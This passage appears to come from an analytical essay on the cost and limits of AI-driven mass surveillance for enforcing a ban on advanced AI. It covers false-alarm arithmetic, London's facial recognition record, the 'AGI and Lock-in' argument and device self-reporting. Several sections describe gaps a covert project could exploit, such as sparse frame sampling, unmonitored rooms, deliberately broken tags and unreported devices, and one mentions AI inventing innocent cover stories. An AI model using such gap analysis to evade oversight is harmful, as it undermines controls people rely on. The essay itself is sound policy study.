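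In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that the United States has 100 million security cameras and that an AI model looks at one frame from each every ten seconds. Each frame takes 1,000 tokens, the units in which a model reads text and images, and a million tokens cost 10 cents. Monitoring all the cameras would then cost about $30 billion a year, or $315 per camera. China has over 600 million cameras, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), so the same monitoring there would cost about $190 billion a year.

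Cameras can be cheap, but a working service costs much more. Oracle's Larry Ellison says his company's body camera costs $70, according to 404 Media's *Larry Ellison’s AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here*. Flock Safety, which sells cameras that record passing cars, charged its first customers $2,000 to $3,000 a year, a16z's *Flock and the Future of Safety in American Cities* reports.

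For storage, suppose that compressed video takes one megabit a second and disks cost $20 a terabyte. A month of one person's video would fill 320 gigabytes, and a whole year of sound alone would fill about 60. A basic tag would then cost roughly this much:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and microphone | $70 device, replaced every two years | $35 a year |
| Storage | One month of video, overwritten continuously | $6 once |
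| AI analysis | One frame every ten seconds, at Patel's price | $315 a year |

That is about $350 per person a year, two and a half times Bostrom's figure, and it excludes data transmission and officers. For eight billion people, the total would be $2.8 trillion a year, a little over 2% of world output. Analyzing one frame a second would raise the cost of analysis alone to $3,150 per person a year.

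These prices may fall quickly. Patel assumes a tenfold drop each year, and *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Even at the slower rate, analysing a frame a second would cost less than $140 per person within two years.

But nobody could buy that much analysis at today's price, because there aren't enough chips. A fairly small model, with 10 billion parameters, performs about 20 billion operations per token. Running it on one frame every ten seconds from eight billion tags would take about 40 million H100s, each running at 40% of full speed, and about 50 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025.

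A ban on advanced AI would complicate this further. The monitoring system would become the largest user of the chips that the treaty confines to inspected sites, so someone would have to check how it used them. If the ban also stopped progress in chips and algorithms, the price of analysis would stop falling.

### Eight million false alarms

Suppose that 500 of the world's eight billion people are working on covert projects. A test catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 495 offenders and eight million innocent people, so about one flag in 16,000 is right. In general, if a share q of people are offenders, the detection probability is d and the false alarm rate is f, the share of flags that are right is

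qd / (qd + (1 − q)f).

With q at one in 16 million, most of the people flagged will be false alarms unless f is also tiny. A second check on the flagged people can reduce this problem, and a third can almost eliminate it, provided that the checks make their mistakes independently. The last column of the table is based instead on the assumption that a tenth of the people whom the first check wrongly flags will also fail every later check.

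| Checks passed through | Offenders still flagged | Innocent people still flagged, independent errors | Innocent people still flagged, a tenth always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 495 | 8 million | 8 million |
| Two | 490 | 8,000 | 807,000 |
| Three | 485 | 8 | 800,000 |

If errors are independent, 98% of the flags that survive three checks are right, but with the shared errors only about one in 1,650 is. Further checks of the same kind would hardly change that. The 800,000 might be chemistry teachers or people who repair computers at home, and a second AI model that analyzes the same recording will flag them for the same reasons as the first.

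In a note, Bostrom suggests a different second check, in which the system would show an anonymised clip to 100 random citizens and forward it to the authorities if at least 10 thought it deserved investigation. If each citizen has a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent person, about 3% of innocent clips go forward. But if an innocent clip looks odd enough to worry one citizen in five, it has a 99.8% chance of going forward. The check therefore filters out most mistakes that citizens make at random, but not mistakes that many of them share. Checking eight million clips a day would also take 800 million viewings, one for every ten people on Earth. And if a clip did show a forbidden technique, the check would reveal it to 100 strangers.

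The number of false alarms is less of an obstacle than it looks. If the test ran once a day, spending ten minutes on each flag would take about 230,000 officers, but 2,000 inspectors, each making 400 visits a year, could visit all 800,000 persistent suspects in a year. Visits work because they give inspectors new information, such as what is in a suspect's cupboard.

Checks in sequence also lose offenders. If each of three checks catches 99% of the offenders who reach it, about 15 of the 500 get through. To catch 99.99% overall, each check would have to catch about 99.997%. If one offender in ten works in a way that the first check does not recognise, it misses those 50, and no officer ever looks at their feeds.

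### What London's cameras found

London's police run one of the best-documented systems for picking out people automatically. Cameras in a busy street scan every passing face, and software alerts officers when one is similar enough to a face on a watchlist of about 18,000 people. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each use of the system. Between 6 January and 16 October, the cameras scanned about 4.6 million faces and produced some 2,900 alerts. Officers confirmed 17 of these as false, or one for every 270,000 faces scanned, so more than 99% of the alerts were apparently right.

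The rate was similar in the force's previous annual figures. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives 10 false alerts among more than three million faces, while the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives 12. The rate was far higher in early 2020. *London’s Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people’s faces without their consent last week* describes a deployment at Oxford Circus that produced eight matches, seven of them wrong. That is about 0.08% of the faces scanned, close to the 0.1% in the example above. The rate has since fallen roughly 200-fold, although one day is a small sample.

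If a test for covert projects had the 2026 false alarm rate, screening eight billion people once would flag about 30,000 innocent people, and about one in 60 flags would be correct. Daily screening would produce 11 million false alarms a year.

The Metropolitan Police's alerts in London are mostly correct, partly because wanted people are common there. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras in a six-month pilot in Croydon and police made 173 arrests, or about one per 2,700 people. British Transport Police also tried the technology at railway stations. By June 2026 they had scanned over 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Their false alarm rate was about as low as the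 Metropolitan Police's, but they had no correct alerts. These results are interim, because the force later extended the trial to November, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026).

Officers review each alert before acting, and the Metropolitan Police say that none of the previous year's false alerts led to an arrest. But human review does not always catch the software's mistakes. SC Media mentions a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. An officer comparing two similar faces may well make the same mistake as the software. The software may also repeatedly misidentify the same people. Eight of the ten false alerts in the BBC's report involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, though the force says this imbalance is not statistically significant in such a small sample.

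The London record does not show how many wanted people walked past without an alert, because misses are not recorded. Measuring them requires a controlled test. Britain's National Physical Laboratory runs such tests for the police, using watchlists of up to 180,000 faces, and measures missed and false matches separately, as Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* explains.

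Face recognition is also a much easier task than finding a covert project, because the police have a photograph of each person they want, while the first project of its kind has no earlier example to match it against. The software made about 83 billion comparisons between a passing face and a listed one, with one confirmed false alarm per five billion. Systems that look for kinds of object instead of particular faces can do much worse. 404 Media reports that AI weapon detectors in American schools have flagged notebooks as weapons and missed real ones.

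### What AI adds

AI makes it cheaper to watch people. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, Stanley (2025) asks readers to imagine police officers and guards on every block and in every shop, watching everyone around the clock and noting what they wear. No country could pay for so many guards, but software can do something similar with existing cameras.

AI can also combine weak clues. A single purchase, search or late night at a workshop may mean little. The emptysqua.re blog post *What Does Privacy Mean Now* argues that language models can deduce facts from scattered disclosures, whereas advertising networks only find correlations. The starting odds that a given person is one of the 500 are one in 16 million. A clue that is ten times as common among offenders as among everyone else multiplies those odds by ten. Seven such clues, if independent, raise the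 probability to 38%, and eight raise it to 86%.

Eight independent clues would be hard to find, because many clues overlap. Somebody who buys computer parts probably also uses more electricity and reads about computing. If eight clues contain only as much information as four independent ones, the odds are still one in 1,600. The monitor would also have to know how common each clue is among offenders, which it could only guess before the first case.

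The third gain is being able to search old recordings. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, notes that people can now ask an AI questions about video footage in ordinary language. A monitor that caught one project could then search everyone else's stored footage for the same equipment or behaviour, which would help when the same blind spot had hidden several projects. This works only for footage that the monitor has kept. It would be most useful against long projects, since short ones may have already succeeded by the time a search finds them.

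### What the sensors never recorded

Information theory sets a firm limit on all of this. If a recording would be the same whether or not a project existed, no analysis of the recording can tell the two cases apart. More generally, processing data can make the information in it easier to use but can't add to it. A mathematician would write that if X is the truth, Y the recording and Z the analyst's conclusion from it, then

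I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality holds for any analyst, however intelligent.

Patel's cheap schedule uses only one frame every ten seconds, so an act that takes two seconds has a 20% chance of appearing at all. Street cameras also don't show what is running inside a building. China has one camera for every two or three people, yet Bitcoin mining has survived the ban there, though lax enforcement may explain much of that.

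Better analysis can still find signals that seemed undetectable, as long as they are in the data. In the household example, a 1.5-kilowatt machine was nearly undetectable because innocent homes differed from the monitor's predictions by about 0.75 kilowatts. An AI that knew who owned an electric car or had relatives staying could predict better. If it halved the error, the chance of finding the machine would rise from 0.1% to 16%, with the same false alarm rate of one in 3.5 million homes. Reaching 99.99% would require cutting the error to about 0.17 kilowatts, less than a quarter of the original. That might be possible, but the AI would have to learn a great deal about each household, mostly from indoor sensors.

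### Research that nobody recognises

A tag would record a physicist writing equations, but the monitor would still have to identify which equations were dangerous. It could compare them with a list of forbidden methods, but a new method would not be on the list, and people looking for dangerous methods would have a reason to steal it.

The monitor could instead flag anything unfamiliar. Even if each person did something new to the records only once a year, this would produce 22 million flags a day, nearly all of them for hobbies, mistakes and honest research. Sorting them would require an AI that understood the subject well enough to see where a new idea led. Such an AI might be acceptable for enforcing a ban on dangerous biology, but if the ban were on advanced AI, a system that could foresee the next AI breakthrough might itself be close to what was banned.

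Thinking leaves even less to record, since neither a neck camera nor a microphone will register an idea that someone works out on a walk. To build anything, though, that person must eventually write code, order parts or run a machine. A monitoring system can wait for those steps if they take months, but if the work takes one afternoon on an ordinary computer, the system has only that afternoon to catch it. Bostrom warns that the time between a discovery and its misuse could be as short as hours or days, and that the kind of system he describes would take many years to build, so governments would have to build it before they knew which discovery they were guarding against.

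AI could make some thinking easier to monitor. When software does the research, its intermediate steps are data on a chip, and inspectors could keep and search that data, but only on chips they control.

### Rules that could last for millions of years

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman gave the strongest argument for lasting enforcement in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work that people can, could pursue a fixed set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The goals of human institutions drift because members die and their successors want different things. An AI system can store its goals digitally and keep copies in many places. If one copy changes, the system can use the others to detect and correct the change. It can also run an unaltered early copy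 of itself to judge whether a proposed change fits the original goals.

Error correction makes this more plausible. Suppose each stored digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping between checks. If the system keeps five independent copies of each digit and uses the majority value, that value will be wrong about once in 100 million checks. Finnveden and colleagues also assume that the institution begins with enough economic and military power to defeat any outside challenge.

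Earlier versions of the idea had less support. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* calls lock-in a weak point of the author's own essay series and says it had no in-depth technical report behind it, only informal notes by Riedel. The 2022 paper filled much of that gap.

However, it defends only the stability of the enforcer's goals, and an enforcer whose goals never change may still fail to find a project. Copying repairs random damage to the rules, but it also reproduces any blind spot, so every copy will miss the same things. With one attempt a year and a detection probability of 99.99%, the average time to the first missed project is 10,000 years. Keeping the risk to 1% over a million years would mean missing no more than one attempt in 100 million. Defenders can reply that an AGI with the world's resources might survive a miss, because it could overpower a small project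 that had succeeded. This is fairly convincing for a rival AI on a few chips, but less so for a pathogen that spreads before anyone notices it.

A ban on advanced AI faces a more basic difficulty because the argument relies on AGI to enforce the rules. The governments imposing the ban would have to exempt that AGI or use weaker systems, to which much of the argument does not apply.

### Broken tags and empty rooms

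The obvious weakness of monitoring everyone is that there would always be gaps. If everyone had a tag that broke once every five years on average, about 4.4 million tags would break every day, and a deliberate failure would look like any other. Repeated failures would be easier to notice. If breakdowns were random, about nine million people would have at least three in a year, but only about 600 would have six or more. The true numbers would be higher because real breakdowns cluster, since some batches are faulty and some jobs are rough on equipment. Even so, the monitor could investigate people with many failures. This weakness therefore matters most for projects short enough to need only one gap.

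Tags would also miss a machine in a room that nobody enters. Fixed cameras in every room would record it, at a much higher price, but desktop computers look much the same whatever they are computing.

AI could help a covert project by replacing staff who might have talked and by coming up with plausible innocent explanations for its odd purchases. But the monitor would have tens of millions of chips, while the project might have a few dozen, so the monitor should easily win any contest that depends on the amount of analysis.

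Once monitoring is dense, better hardware probably still helps the hider more than the monitor. Cheaper computing lets the monitor analyse more frames. Going from one frame every ten seconds to one a second raises the chance of recording a two-second act from 20% to certainty, but extra frames add little after that. The hider's gain does not level off so soon. In the household example, making the machine a few times smaller hid it almost completely. Sensors would also get cheaper, so the monitor would gain more while large areas remained uncovered. Once those areas were covered, further improvements would mostly make the project smaller.

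### Reporting built into every device

If every processor reported its own work, the monitor would not have to guess from heat or video, and small projects would be as easy to detect as large ones. Location checks on AI chips are already a step toward this, though they show only where a chip is. Since few factories make advanced chips, governments could in principle require self-reporting in all new advanced chips.

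The reports would still need interpreting. A simple one might give the number of operations a device had performed. That would expose a gaming computer that ran at full speed for a year, but it would also flag the computers of animators, scientists and people who had left a program running by mistake. A fuller report would describe the calculation, and software would have to recognise it as forbidden. Software should be able to recognise a known training method, but a new one would raise the same difficulty as the physicist's unfamiliar equations. The monitor would, however, have a complete record to search later.

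Gaps in monitoring would matter more if a dangerous project needed fewer devices. Suppose the world had ten billion phones and computers and reporting worked on 99.99% of them. A million devices would not report, many of them old machines made before reporting was required. Few people could assemble thousands of these without attracting attention, but a project that needed only one could be using any of the million. A biological project might not need a computer at all.
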